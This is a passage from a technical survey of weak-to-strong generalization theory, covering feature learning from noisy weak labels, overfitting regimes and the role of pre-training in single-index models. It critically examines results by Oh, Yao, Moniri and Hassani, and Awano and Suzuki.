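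The idea of learning from inputs with both an easy and a hard pattern, which Oh and colleagues use, comes from Shin, Cooper and Sala's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024). Shin and colleagues call the share of these inputs the overlap density. They adapt the expansion condition of Lang and colleagues to bound the student's error on inputs with only the hard pattern, starting from the supervisor's mostly correct labels on inputs with both. They also tested the idea with Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) supervising Llama 3 (8 billion), using an algorithm that estimates which inputs have both patterns. The student generally improved more on its supervisor as the overlap density rose.

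However, the students in these language-model tests were linear probes, and those in the synthetic tests were logistic regressions. A student can therefore learn a hard pattern from overlapping inputs without trainable features if a linear model can already detect the pattern. Oh and colleagues contribute a hard signal that a linear model on the inputs cannot detect, and a proof that gradient descent on the student's filters learns it.

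### When few weak labels are enough

The student can lower its training loss by learning the signals or by memorizing each example's noise patch. A noise patch has squared length about $\sigma^2 d$, which can be far larger than $\|\mu\|^2$ or $\|\nu\|^2$. But each patch appears in only one example, while the signals recur across examples. Which is faster depends mainly on the number of weak labels $n$.

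In what Oh and colleagues call the data-scarce regime, memorization is faster. Up to a large constant and a logarithmic factor, this means

$$n \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{(2p_e+p_b)\,\|\mu\|^2}.$$

The student then fits all its weak labels, including the wrong ones. Whether it also classifies new inputs correctly depends on

$$Q = \frac{n\,p_b^2\,\|\nu\|^4}{\sigma^4 d}.$$

If $Q$ is above some constant, then with high probability

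$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; (p_e+p_b)\exp\!\left(-\frac{n(2p_e+p_b)^2\|\mu\|^4}{C\sigma^4d}\right) + p_h\,e^{-Q/C},$$

where $C$ is another constant. If $Q$ is below a smaller constant, the student's error is at least $0.12\,p_h$. Oh and colleagues call the first case benign overfitting and the second harmful overfitting.

A rough calculation shows where $Q$ comes from. The surplus of correctly labelled hard patches is proportional to $n p_b$, so after training the response to a new hard patch is proportional to $n p_b\|\nu\|^2$. Training also adds the noise of $n$ examples to the filters. That noise is unrelated to the noise in a new input, so its contributions to the response partly cancel, and their sum is of size $\sigma^2\sqrt{nd}$. Dividing the response to the hard patch by this noise and squaring the result gives $Q$, which is therefore a squared signal-to-noise ratio for the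 hard signal. The first exponent in the bound contains the same ratio for the easy signal.

Ordinary training on true labels has a threshold of the same form. The *Feature Learning Tutorial* gives a theorem by Kou and colleagues (2023) for a ReLU network, in which overfitting is benign or harmful depending on how $n\|\mu\|^4$ compares with $\sigma^4 d$. Weak supervision adds the factor $p_b^2$, where $p_b$ is the proportion of inputs with both signals, so halving that proportion quadruples the number of weak labels the student needs.

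The failure half of the theorem shows that the student cannot get close to zero error when $Q$ is small, but it doesn't rule out an improvement over the supervisor. The supervisor's error is about $0.5\,p_h$, so a student with an error of $0.12\,p_h$ would have removed about three quarters of it.

The success half, in contrast, proves a gain for a student that fits every weak label, where the misfit inequality guarantees none. The student memorizes the wrong labels through its responses to particular noise patches, and those responses have almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs. Wu and Sahai describe a similar effect for students with fixed features, as do Xue and colleagues.

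Both halves also require $p_b$ to be larger than $p_h$ by a large constant factor, which the paper does not specify. Since the supervisor's error is about $p_h/2$, the theorem applies only to supervisors that are quite accurate. If the factor were 10, for example, the supervisor's error would have to be below 5%.

### Early success and later decline with many weak labels

With enough weak labels, the student learns both signals before it memorizes the noise. This data-abundant regime requires

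$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{p_b\,\|\nu\|^2},$$

again up to a large constant and a logarithmic factor. Here Oh and colleagues prove a result about a student that stops early, at a time of order $m/\big(\eta(2p_e+p_b)\|\mu\|^2\big)$. At that time it predicts the true label of every training input. It therefore agrees with all the correct weak labels and disagrees with all the wrong ones. Its error on new inputs obeys a bound of the same form as before.

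The student's training accuracy at that point equals the supervisor's accuracy on the same inputs. In the example with 1,000 inputs, it would be 85%, and the other 15% would be the labels the supervisor got wrong. As with fixed features, the weak labels alone give no reason to stop there.

The theorem does not cover what happens after that time. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, test accuracy often declined with further training and then levelled off near or below the supervisor's accuracy. They give an intuitive explanation but do not prove it. Once the student has learned the signals, its loss derivative is small on correctly labelled examples and large on wrongly labelled ones. The wrong labels, though fewer, can then outweigh the correct ones, and the student starts to unlearn the hard signal.

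Let $z$ be the student's output on hard-only inputs, with positive values favouring the true label. Under the logistic loss, correctly labelled hard-only inputs push $z$ up with strength $1/(1+e^{z})$, and wrongly labelled ones push it down with strength $1/(1+e^{-z})$. There are equally many of each, so together they pull $z$ towards zero. Only the both-signal inputs keep $z$ positive, and they push it up with strength $1/(1+e^{b})$, where $b$ is the student's output on them.

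As the student learns the easy signal more strongly, $b$ grows and this support weakens. With the proportions above, the forces balance at $z\approx0.55$ when $b=1$, but at $z\approx0.013$ when $b=5$. When the output for a hard-only input is this weak, the input's noise can easily cause the student to misclassify it. This calculation ignores the noise that the student memorizes, so it illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it.

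Here, the rate at which the student learns the hard signal changes during training and can even become negative. Unlike with fixed features, no fixed set of eigenvalues determines whether the student learns the concept or the supervisor's errors first.

### The experiments

Oh and colleagues simulated this setting with $d=2000$, $\|\mu\|=0.4$, $\|\nu\|=0.35$, $\sigma=0.1$, $p_e=0.4$ and $p_b=p_h=0.3$. With these values, the noise patches have length about 4.5, more than ten times that of the signals. They trained the supervisor on 5,000 true labels, and it reached a test accuracy of 0.851. The theory predicts that the supervisor classifies every input with an easy signal correctly and guesses on the rest, which would give an accuracy of 0.85. The student had 50 positive and 50 negative filters.

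The next table gives $Q$ for each number of weak labels, along with the corresponding quantity for the easy signal, $n(2p_e+p_b)^2\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma^4d)$.

| Weak labels | Easy-signal quantity | Hard-signal quantity $Q$ | Student's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 11.6 | 0.5 | close to the supervisor's |
| 2,000 | 310 | 13.5 | above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | 3,100 | 135 | near-perfect, then declining |

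With 75 labels, the student fitted all its training data but did not improve on its supervisor. The easy signal was well above the noise but the hard signal was below it, which suggests that the student could learn only what its supervisor had already learned. With 2,000 labels, the hard signal was also clearly above the noise, and the student ended up more accurate than its supervisor. With 20,000, test accuracy rose faster than training accuracy and became nearly perfect while training accuracy was still close to the supervisor's 0.85. Further training raised training accuracy but lowered test accuracy.

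These runs illustrate the theorems but do not satisfy their conditions. With these values, the data-scarce regime ends at about 114 labels and the data-abundant regime begins at about 544, even without the constant and the logarithmic factor. Oh and colleagues use the run with 2,000 labels to illustrate scarce data because training accuracy at first rose faster than test accuracy, but that run is outside the scarce regime. The theorems also require $p_b$ to be much larger than $p_h$, whereas the two shares are equal here. The student still succeeded, which suggests that the theorems' conditions are stricter than necessary.

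The theorems also require more dimensions than weak labels, whereas the largest run had ten labels per dimension. The decline may therefore have a second explanation. On hard-only inputs, the supervisor's label depends largely on $w\cdot\xi$, a fixed linear function of the noise patch. A positive filter $w$ and a negative filter $-w$ reproduce this function exactly, because $\max(0,w\cdot\xi)-\max(0,-w\cdot\xi)=w\cdot\xi$. With 20,000 labels, the student may have learned the rule behind the supervisor's mistakes instead of merely forgetting the hard signal. If so, its late mistakes on new inputs should coincide with the supervisor's more often than chance. Oh and colleagues do not report whether they do.

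They also ran a test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They multiplied the pixels of digits 4 to 9 by 0.02, which makes these digits almost invisible, and left 0 to 3 bright. They replaced a five-pixel border in each image with random noise, then joined pairs of images that were both even or both odd. The task was to tell even pairs from odd ones. Pairs of bright digits act as easy-only inputs, mixed pairs as both-signal inputs and pairs of dark digits as hard-only inputs. The supervisor was a network with one hidden layer, trained on 500 true labels, and the student was a larger convolutional network. The accuracies below are averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

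| Weak labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% (0.45) | 84.62% (3.95) | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% (0.13) | 88.34% (1.28) | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% (1.50) | 88.46% (2.85) | +2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69% (0.52) | 87.44% (2.73) | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% (1.39) | 86.55% (1.22) | +0.69 |

The average gain is largest at 1,000 to 1,500 labels, which fits the expectation that the network fails with too few labels and overtrains with many. But with only five runs at each label count, the gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs only at 1,000 labels, so the later decline could be chance.

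The dark digits also differ from the theory's hard signals in that they are faint but don't vary in sign. If all ten digits are equally common, 36% of the pairs contain two dark digits, and a supervisor that guessed on those and got everything else right would have 82% accuracy. The actual supervisor reached about 86%, so it could apparently read some dark digits. The experiment therefore tests how the gain depends on the number of labels, not whether a student can learn a concept that its supervisor cannot represent.

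A gain that peaks at an intermediate number of labels isn't evidence of feature learning either. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that the same pattern occurs in students with fixed features. They also cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) on distillation, the training of one language model on another's outputs. In those experiments, a student trained on more and more labels from a weaker teacher eventually lost its advantage.

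### Did training make the concept linearly decodable?

After successful training, the label is linearly decodable from the student's features, since the fixed last layer predicts it from them with almost no error. It is harder to tell whether the label was linearly decodable before training, because the student starts with random ReLU filters, which can already capture a lot of nonlinear information about the input.

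Suppose we freeze a large number of random filters and train only a head. Give each filter $u$ the weight

$$|u\cdot\nu_1| - |u\cdot\nu_{-1}|.$$

Filters that happen to be aligned with $\nu_1$ or $-\nu_1$ get large positive weights, and filters aligned with $\nu_{-1}$ or $-\nu_{-1}$ get large negative ones. Averaged over infinitely many filters with standard Gaussian entries, the output on a patch $\pm\nu_1$ is

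$$\Big(\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi\Big)\|\nu\|^2 \;\approx\; 0.18\,\|\nu\|^2,$$

whichever sign the patch has. It is the negative of this on $\pm\nu_{-1}$, and zero on easy signals and noise. A linear head on enough frozen random filters can therefore read the hard signal.

The number of filters needed depends on the noise. With the simulation's values, a rough calculation suggests that this head would misclassify about a third of the hard-only inputs with 100 filters (the number the student has), about 7% with 1,000, and well below 1% with 5,000. The best possible head on 100 filters would probably not do much better. So training plausibly made the concept much easier to decode from the student's own 100 features, but the concept was probably already decodable from a wider network with the same kind of random filters.

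Oh and colleagues do not report a comparison with a head on frozen random filters. Without it, their results show that a network can form detectors for a nonlinear concept while training on weak labels, but not that the concept was impossible to decode beforehand or that the gain required trainable features. Constructing the head above also requires knowing the hard signals. A head trained only on weak labels might not find similar weights, although the inputs containing both signals would favor them somewhat. The most informative experiment would train students with frozen features, at several widths, on the same weak labels. It would also use true labels to measure how well a probe reads the hard signal before and after training.

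With enough weak labels, the error of Oh and colleagues' student approaches zero, while the supervisor's stays near $p_h/2$. Oh and colleagues count wrong classifications. Medvedev and colleagues give a lower limit on the student's error and extend it to a broad class of learning rules, but their limit concerns squared error. Classification error also goes to zero for Wu and Sahai's student, whose features are fixed. Oh and colleagues' student may therefore appear to beat the limit because of how error is measured, not because it learns features.

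Awano and Suzuki object instead that this student has no pre-training and that its architecture is unlike a language model's. The lack of pre-training matters because the proof uses the random initial weights. These weights must make about half of the filters for each label lean towards each sign of the hard signal, and they must be small enough for training to overwrite. A pre-trained student starts with large weights that already encode other things, which might make the hard signal easier to learn or leave too few filters that respond to one of its signs.

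## What pre-training must supply before features can be learned from weak labels

Oh and colleagues' student starts from random weights, but a language model starts weak-to-strong training with features that already encode a great deal of information. Three analyses from 2025 and 2026 build some of that information into the student's starting weights. In all three, the concept depends on the input only through one or a few directions in a high-dimensional space. The analyses differ in how much information about these directions the starting weights contain.

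### Concepts that depend on one direction

A single-index model is a function of the form

$$y = f(v\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $f$ is a function of one variable, called the link function. A student of the same form, $f(w\cdot x)$, is a network with one hidden unit. If it already has the right $f$, it only has to turn $w$ towards $v$. Its single feature changes during training and nothing after that feature is trained, so this is feature learning in its simplest form.

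Learning the direction $v$ can greatly reduce the number of parameters to fit. If $f$ is a cubic polynomial, a linear head on all products of up to three coordinates can represent the concept for any $v$, but it has about $d^3/6$ coefficients. For $d = 1000$, that is about 170 million coefficients, while $v$ has 1,000 entries.

How hard it is to find $v$ depends on $f$. For standard Gaussian inputs, the natural building blocks are the Hermite polynomials:

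$$\mathrm{He}_1 = z, \quad \mathrm{He}_2 = z^2-1, \quad \mathrm{He}_3 = z^3-3z, \quad \mathrm{He}_4 = z^4-6z^2+3.$$

Let $m = w\cdot v$ be the overlap between two directions of length 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{He}_j(w\cdot x)\,\mathrm{He}_k(v\cdot x)\big] = k!\,m^k \ \text{ if } j=k, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The information exponent of $f$ is the smallest $k\ge1$ for which the Hermite polynomial $\mathrm{He}_k$ has a nonzero coefficient in the Hermite expansion of $f$. It is 1 for a ReLU, whose expansion has a linear term, 2 for $z^2$, and 3 for $\mathrm{He}_3$.

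When $f=\mathrm{He}_3/\sqrt6$, which has a mean square of 1, the student's output has a correlation of $m^3$ with the truth. At an overlap of $m=0.1$ the correlation is only 0.001, so the training loss is almost the same as for a direction unrelated to the concept. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope towards $v$ is about $3m^2$ when $m$ is small. With little overlap, the gradient therefore provides almost no information about which way to adjust the student's direction.

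### Why a random start fails

The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the vector's overlap with any fixed direction is about $1/\sqrt d$. When $d = 10{,}000$, the overlap is about 0.01, and the student's output has a correlation of about $0.01^3$, or one in a million, with an $\mathrm{He}_3$ concept.

Suppose the student takes one gradient step on each of $\alpha d$ fresh examples with true labels, using step size $\delta/d$ and rescaling $w$ to length 1 after every step. On average, a step increases the overlap $m$ by about $3\delta m^2/d$, which is $3\delta/d^2$ at the start. At that rate, the whole run adds about $3\alpha\delta/d$, which is negligible compared with the starting overlap of $1/\sqrt d$. Each step also changes the overlap by a random amount of order $\delta/d$. These changes partly cancel, and their sum after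 $\alpha d$ steps is of order $1/\sqrt d$. The overlap is therefore still of order $1/\sqrt d$ when training ends.

With exponent 1, each step adds an amount of order $\delta/d$ in the right direction however small the overlap is, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough. With exponent 2, the overlap grows exponentially, and the student needs more examples by a factor of about $\log d$. For an exponent $k$ above 2, Awano and Suzuki cite a result by Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2021) that this kind of training needs about $d^{k-1}$ examples, which is 100 million for $\mathrm{He}_3$ with $d = 10{,}000$.

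Yao and colleagues adapt a theorem by Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen (2025) to make the failure precise. If the exponent is at least 3, the student is initialized randomly and the number of examples is proportional to $d$, then in the limit of large $d$ training does not change the student's expected squared distance from $v$, even with true labels. The student therefore does worse than any supervisor whose overlap with $v$ stays above a fixed positive number as $d$ grows.

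Yao and colleagues conclude that pre-training is necessary for weak-to-strong generalization in language models, but the theorem covers only one training method and one amount of data. With more examples, the same method succeeds from a random start. Awano and Suzuki cite another method, which transforms the labels first and needs only about $d$ examples for polynomial link functions. Oh and colleagues' student also succeeds from random weights, because its updates don't shrink when a filter's overlap with a signal is small.

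### A region where the gradient points towards the truth

Yao and colleagues then give the student a better start. They model pre-training as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one, $u$, where the variance is $1+\lambda$. With $\alpha d$ unlabelled examples, PCA can detect $u$ if $\lambda$ is larger than $1/\sqrt\alpha$. The student starts from the direction PCA finds, but PCA does not determine the sign of $u$, so the student uses whichever sign fits the weak labels better.

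Pre-training in this model uses no information about the concept, so it helps only if the direction of largest variance happens to be close to $v$. The theorem assumes that it is close, and the overlap $\rho = |u\cdot v|$ measures how close.

The supervisor is $f(v_w\cdot x)$ for a fixed direction $v_w$ that has a positive overlap with $v$. Write $L(w)$ for the student's loss against the truth and $L_w(w)$ for its loss against the weak labels. Let $\phi$ be an upper bound on the distance between the gradients of these two losses, so that it measures the supervisor's bias. Yao and colleagues prove that there is a region around the truth, containing all directions with $w\cdot v\ge\tau$, in which

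$$\langle\nabla L_w(w),\;w-v\rangle \;\ge\; \mu\,\|w-v\|^2-\phi\,\|w-v\|.$$

When the left side is positive, a small gradient step on the weak labels brings the student closer to the truth. The term with $\mu$ is the pull toward the truth, which grows with the square of the student's distance from it. The term with $\phi$ is the most by which the supervisor's bias can reduce that pull. The left side is guaranteed to be positive as long as the student is further than $\phi/\mu$ from the truth.

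The proof starts at $w=v$, where the loss against the true labels has curvature at least $2\mu$ in every direction. Since the derivatives of $f$ are bounded, the curvature changes gradually and stays at least $\mu$ within some distance of $v$. Replacing the true labels with weak ones changes the gradient by at most $\phi$, which gives the second term.

The main theorem requires the student to start inside the region, the step size to be small and the bias to satisfy $\phi\le\mu\sqrt{(1-\tau)/2}$. After $T$ steps,

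$$\mathbb{E}\,\|w_T-v\|^2 \;\le\; q^T(2-2\tau)+(1-q^T)\Big(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\Big)+o(1), \qquad q=1-\frac{\delta\mu}{d}.$$

The bound starts at $2-2\tau$, the squared distance from the truth to the edge of the region, and falls towards the expression in the large brackets as training continues. The first part of that expression comes from the noise in individual examples, which the constant $G$ limits, and this part shrinks with a smaller step size. The second part comes from the supervisor's bias, which neither more data nor a smaller step size removes. Most of the proof is spent showing that noise almost never pushes the student out of the region.

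The region's size doesn't depend on $d$, whereas a random start gets further from the truth, relative to that size, as $d$ grows. But the region that Yao and colleagues can prove is very small, with radii of 6.1, 0.6 and 2.7 degrees around the truth in their three worked examples. Only the 0.6-degree case, based on the tanh function, has an information exponent of 3 as the theorem requires. The 6.1-degree case is a smoothed ReLU with exponent 1, and the 2.7-degree case has an exponent of at most 2 because its second derivative is positive everywhere. They stress that these radii are worst-case figures and that the usable region in their simulations is far wider.

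### Whether the bound proves a gain

The theorem limits the student's distance from the truth, but showing that the student improves on the supervisor requires comparing that distance with the supervisor's, $D=\|v_w-v\|$. Yao and colleagues do not compare the floor with $D$, and the calculation below is not in their paper.

At $w=v_w$ the student reproduces every weak label. Its loss on those labels is zero, and so is the gradient. If $v_w$ is inside the region, the inequality above must hold there too, so

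$$0\;\ge\;\mu D^2-\phi D, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D\le\frac{\phi}{\mu}.$$

The floor contains $2\phi^2/\mu^2$, which is then at least $2D^2$, so the limit of the bound is at least twice the supervisor's squared distance from the truth. Stopping early doesn't help, because at any $T$ the bound is a weighted average of $2-2\tau$ and the floor, and $2-2\tau$ is at least $D^2$ since the supervisor is inside the region. The bound therefore can't show that the student is closer to the truth than such a supervisor.

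If the supervisor is outside the region, $D^2$ is larger than $2-2\tau$ while the bound is at most $2-2\tau$, so the student ends up closer to the truth than the supervisor. But the student started inside the region, so it was already closer before training on the weak labels. In this case, the theorem shows only that the student is still closer after training.

Even this case may be empty, because a supervisor outside the region can have too much bias for the theorem. Take $f=\mathrm{He}_3/\sqrt6$ and standard Gaussian inputs, and let $\gamma=v_w\cdot v$ be the supervisor's overlap with the truth. Here $\mu$ is 1.5. At $w=v$ the two gradients differ by

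$$3\,\|v-\gamma^2v_w\| = 3\sqrt{1-2\gamma^3+\gamma^4}\;\ge\;3\sqrt{1-\gamma},$$

so $\phi$ is at least $3\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. The theorem allows at most $1.5\sqrt{(1-\tau)/2}\approx1.06\sqrt{1-\tau}$. Outside the region $\gamma$ is smaller than $\tau$, so the allowance is below $1.06\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, about a third of the bias that the supervisor has at the least. Every supervisor that meets the condition is therefore inside the region, and the theorem certifies no gain for this concept. (Strictly, $\mathrm{He}_3$ breaks the requirement of bounded derivatives and these inputs have no direction of extra variance, but Yao and colleagues use the same polynomial in their simulations.)

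Two students at the same distance from the truth can also have different errors. When inputs vary more along $u$, a mistake in that direction increases the error more than an equally large mistake in another.

### How a student can still improve in passing

The student may still improve even though the bound is weak. With standard Gaussian inputs, the loss on the weak labels depends only on the overlap between $w$ and $v_w$. If that overlap is positive at the start, small gradient steps on the average loss move the student along the shortest arc on the sphere from its starting direction to the supervisor's. The student ends as a copy of its supervisor, but along the way it may pass closer to the true direction than either endpoint is.

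If the supervisor's overlap with the truth is 0.5 and the student's initial error is perpendicular to the supervisor's error, the best overlap on the arc is easy to calculate.

| Student's overlap at the start | Best overlap on the way | Overlap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.5 |

The two errors partly cancel along the arc, as they would if one averaged two independent estimates. The student that starts at 0.4 is behind its supervisor at first but overtakes it. A student that starts at 0.1 gains almost nothing, and it moves slowly because the initial pull towards the supervisor is 49 times weaker than for a student at 0.7. If pre-training and the supervisor err in the same direction, the errors don't cancel, and the best point on the arc is its better end. As with early stopping on fixed features, one can't tell from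 the weak labels when the student has reached its best point.

Yao and colleagues simulated a similar case with $d=200$, the link function $z^3-3z$, $\lambda=15$ and a supervisor with an overlap of 0.5. In their first experiment, they varied $\rho$ from 0 to 1 and trained the student for 30 steps. It outperformed its supervisor only when $\rho$ was above a threshold they put at about 0.6. In the second, they started the student at the four overlaps in the table and trained for 2,000 steps. The student that started at 0.1 never overtook the supervisor. The students that started at 0.7 and 0.9 improved rapidly, levelled off and then drifted slowly back towards the supervisor's level. This is consistent with a student passing near the truth on its way to the supervisor.

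However, both successful students started closer to the truth than the supervisor. The supervisor's distance from the truth is 1, while a student with an overlap of 0.7 starts at 0.77 and one with an overlap of 0.9 starts at 0.45. The threshold of 0.6 in the first experiment is also close to 0.5, the overlap at which a student starts as close to the truth as the supervisor. The runs suggest that weak labels can improve a student that pre-training has already placed ahead of its supervisor, but they are weaker evidence that a student can start behind and overtake it.

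The simulated concept is also easier than the theorem's. The polynomial $z^3-3z$ has exponent 3 when $z$ has variance 1, but in these simulations $z=v\cdot x$ has variance $1+15\rho^2$. The derivative $3z^2-3$ then averages $45\rho^2$ instead of zero, so the concept has a linear part and its exponent is 1 whenever $\rho$ is positive. Yao and colleagues' measurements on Pythia and OLMo language models do not supply the missing test, because they trained only a linear head in those experiments.

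### A hard direction known in advance

Moniri and Hassani consider a task with two components and let the student know one of them beforehand. The truth is

$$y=\sigma_e(\beta_e\cdot x)+\sigma_h(\beta_h\cdot x),$$

with two perpendicular directions. The easy link function $\sigma_e$ has information exponent 1, and the hard one, $\sigma_h$, has a higher exponent. Their example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to that language. Logical reasoning is hard to learn, but a model may already have acquired it from other tasks.

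Both models are two-layer networks. The supervisor's first layer starts with random weights and takes one gradient step on true labels. To a good approximation, that step adds a multiple of the average of $y\,x$ to the weights of each hidden unit. The average is

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x]=c\,\beta_e,$$

where $c$ is the weight of $\mathrm{He}_1$ in $\sigma_e$. The hard component contributes nothing because it has no linear part. So the supervisor picks up the easy direction and misses the hard one.

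The student's first layer starts as random weights plus the matrix $\tau\,\bar a\,\beta_h^\top$, where $\bar a$ is a vector of length 1 and $\tau$ is the strength of this prior knowledge. This matrix encodes the hard direction $\beta_h$ exactly but contains no information about the easy direction $\beta_e$. The student then takes a single gradient step on the supervisor's labels. These labels contain a linear part along $\beta_e$, so the student learns the easy direction in the same way the supervisor did. Moniri and Hassani prove that after this step the first layer is aligned with both directions, when the numbers of examples and hidden units grow in proportion to $d$.

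(The paper measures alignment by the length of $W\beta$, where $W$ is the first layer. A purely random first layer with $p$ units already gives a length of about $\sqrt{p/d}$, which doesn't vanish, so the statements make sense only for what has been added to the random weights.)

The theorem is about directions in the first layer and doesn't compare the two models' errors. The student would gain from the retained direction only if its last layer used it correctly, and Moniri and Hassani do not train that layer. The supervisor has learned nothing about the hard component, so there is no reason to expect a last layer fitted to its labels to give the hard feature any weight. The student would need to keep a suitable last layer from pre-training or get true labels.

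Moniri and Hassani also restrict their analysis to one step of training on the supervisor's labels. They note that excessive training on these labels could make the student forget the hard direction.

### Finding a direction inside a known subspace

Awano and Suzuki assume less prior knowledge and follow training over many steps. Their truth is a reward, a score for a model's response, that adds up $K$ tasks:

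$$r^*(x)=\sum_{k=1}^K \pi_k\,\sigma_k(\theta_k\cdot x).$$

Each task has its own direction $\theta_k$, which lies in an $s$-dimensional subspace $V_k$, where $s$ is much smaller than $d$. One task is the target. The supervisor is a small network that already does this task well but none of the others, and all its hidden units are nearly aligned with the target direction. The student is a larger two-layer network with a separate group of hidden units for each task.

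At the start, the student's target units lie in the target subspace, up to a small error, but point in random directions within it. Their overlap with the target direction is therefore about $1/\sqrt s$ instead of $1/\sqrt d$. In the paper's simulations, $d=1024$ and $s=128$, so the overlap is about 0.09 instead of 0.03.

Training then differs from ordinary fine-tuning in three respects.

The student generates its own training inputs, and the supervisor labels them. Almost all of these inputs lie in the target subspace, and the share that falls outside must be smaller than about $1/\sqrt s$. Concentrating the inputs this way removes nearly all the noise from the other $d-s$ dimensions. This setup idealizes a language model that writes examples on a topic it knows.

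The student clips the weak label $r$ to a small range and then trains on $r\,e^{r}=r+r^2+\tfrac12r^3+\dots$ instead of $r$ itself. If the link function is $\mathrm{He}_4$, the label has information exponent 4 and the pull on a unit with overlap $m$ is proportional to $m^3$. But the square of $\mathrm{He}_4$ contains the term $96\,\mathrm{He}_2$, so the transformed label has exponent 2 and a pull proportional to $m$. At $m=1/\sqrt{128}$, the pull is 128 times stronger, ignoring constants. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any such transformation can reach. For polynomials, it is 2 if the link function is even and 1 otherwise.

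The theorem requires an even link function for the target task. With an odd one such as $\mathrm{He}_3$, the $r^3$ term has a linear part that would pull all units towards the target direction regardless of their overlap with it, including units that encode other tasks. The student would find the target direction more easily but lose its other features.

Under these conditions, Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant share of the student's target units align with the target direction after about $s^{3/2}$ weak labels, up to logarithmic factors. A target with exponent 2 in $s$ dimensions would normally need about $s$. The extra factor of $\sqrt{s}$ arises because each of the few inputs outside the subspace can push a unit far out of it, so the proof needs smaller steps.

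The student needs far fewer labels than its supervisor. According to Awano and Suzuki, a supervisor that also knows the subspace needs about $d^{p/2}s^{(p-2)/2}$ true labels for information exponent $p$. For $\mathrm{He}_4$ with $d=1024$ and $s=128$, this is about 130 million, while the student's $s^{3/2}$ is about 1,400, ignoring constants and logarithms in both cases. The comparison favours the student because its supervisor trains on inputs from all $d$ dimensions and without the label transformation.

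The student does not have to become better than its supervisor at the target task, though. The theorem guarantees an overlap of at least $1-\tilde\varepsilon$ with the target direction, where $\tilde\varepsilon$ can be no smaller, up to logarithmic factors, than the largest of three numbers:

- the supervisor's error on the target task
- the misalignment of the supervisor's own units
- the share of inputs outside the target subspace

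The student's guaranteed alignment is thus no better than the supervisor's. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it learns the target direction while keeping features, useful for other tasks, that the supervisor never had. This is an advantage when measuring the whole reward, but it doesn't show that the student corrects the supervisor's mistakes on the concept the supervisor labeled.

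### What the student keeps and what it forgets

The guarantee for the other tasks also concerns directions. A unit that encodes task $k$ loses at most an amount of order

$$\|\Sigma w\|^2+\tilde\varepsilon+\frac{\chi_k}{\sqrt s}$$

of its overlap with $\theta_k$, again up to logarithmic factors. Here $\Sigma w$ is the part of the unit's starting direction that lies in the target subspace. The number $\chi_k$ compares how strongly training acts on the two groups of units. It must be small, which means that task $k$ needs more hidden units than the target task, a smaller weight in the reward, or both.

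Awano and Suzuki contrast this with standard supervised fine-tuning of the same student, where the inputs come from all $d$ dimensions and the labels are the target task's true values, untransformed, with some noise. If the similarity between another task's direction and the target's exceeds about $1/\sqrt s$, many of that task's units turn towards the target direction and lose the feature they had. They reach the target direction no later than the units that were supposed to learn it.

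The difference comes from how the pull depends on the overlap. Suppose the link function is $\mathrm{He}_4$, the two directions have an overlap of 0.3, and both tasks have the same weight in the reward. The other task's units then start with an overlap of 0.3 with the target direction, while the target units start at about 0.09. Suppose also that the other task has eight times as many units, which makes the pull on each of them eight times weaker. Under standard fine-tuning, the pull grows with the cube of the overlap, so the larger initial overlap outweighs the weaker pull, and the other task's units take only about 70% as long as the target units.

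With transformed labels, the pull on each unit is proportional to its overlap with the target direction, so this overlap grows exponentially for all units, but eight times more slowly for those of the other task. By the time the target units are aligned, the other units' overlap has risen only from 0.3 to about 0.4. They have turned by about 7 degrees and still have an overlap of 0.99 with their own direction.

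The paper's simulations use these values, with 64 units for the target task and 512 for the other, and their results agree with this estimate. After 10,000 steps on weak labels, the target units with a favourable start had an overlap of about 0.95 with the target direction, and the other task's units had kept an overlap of almost 1 with their own direction. Under standard fine-tuning, the target units had not converged after 20 million steps, and by then the other task's units had reached an overlap of about 0.8 with the target direction.

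These simulations don't show a gain on the target task either. Awano and Suzuki built the supervisor by adding a little noise to the true direction. Noise of the size they describe should leave the supervisor's overlap with that direction at about 0.995, above the student's 0.95.

The two training methods differ in their inputs and in how they transform the labels, as well as in who provides the labels, so comparing them does not show that weak labels protect features better than true ones. The same theorem covers a supervisor without errors, so true labels on the same inputs, with the same transformation, would protect the other features at least as well. The weak supervisor matters because it can label any input the student generates, whereas true labels are usually available only for a fixed set of examples. Burns and colleagues' protocol also uses a fixed set of inputs and does not transform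 the labels in this way, so in those respects it resembles the method that causes forgetting. Awano and Suzuki also note that their forgetting result applies to one algorithm, and that explicit regularization could probably prevent the forgetting.

Like Moniri and Hassani, Awano and Suzuki do not analyse the training of the last layer. They explain that training it in the usual way would undo the benefit. The weak labels contain no signal for the other tasks, so fitting the last layer to these labels would drive the weights on those tasks' units to zero, and the output would no longer use the features even though they survive. They suggest penalising changes to the last layer as a possible remedy, but do not analyse it.

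| Result | What the student knows beforehand | What training on weak labels adds | Is a strict gain on the target concept proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | The link function, and a direction inside a small region around the true one | A bound on the distance from the truth that falls to a floor set by the supervisor's bias | No. If the supervisor is inside the region, the bound is never below its squared distance. If it is outside, the student was closer from the start |
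| Moniri and Hassani | The exact hard direction, and nothing about the easy one | Alignment with the easy direction after one gradient step | No. The theorem concerns alignment, not error |
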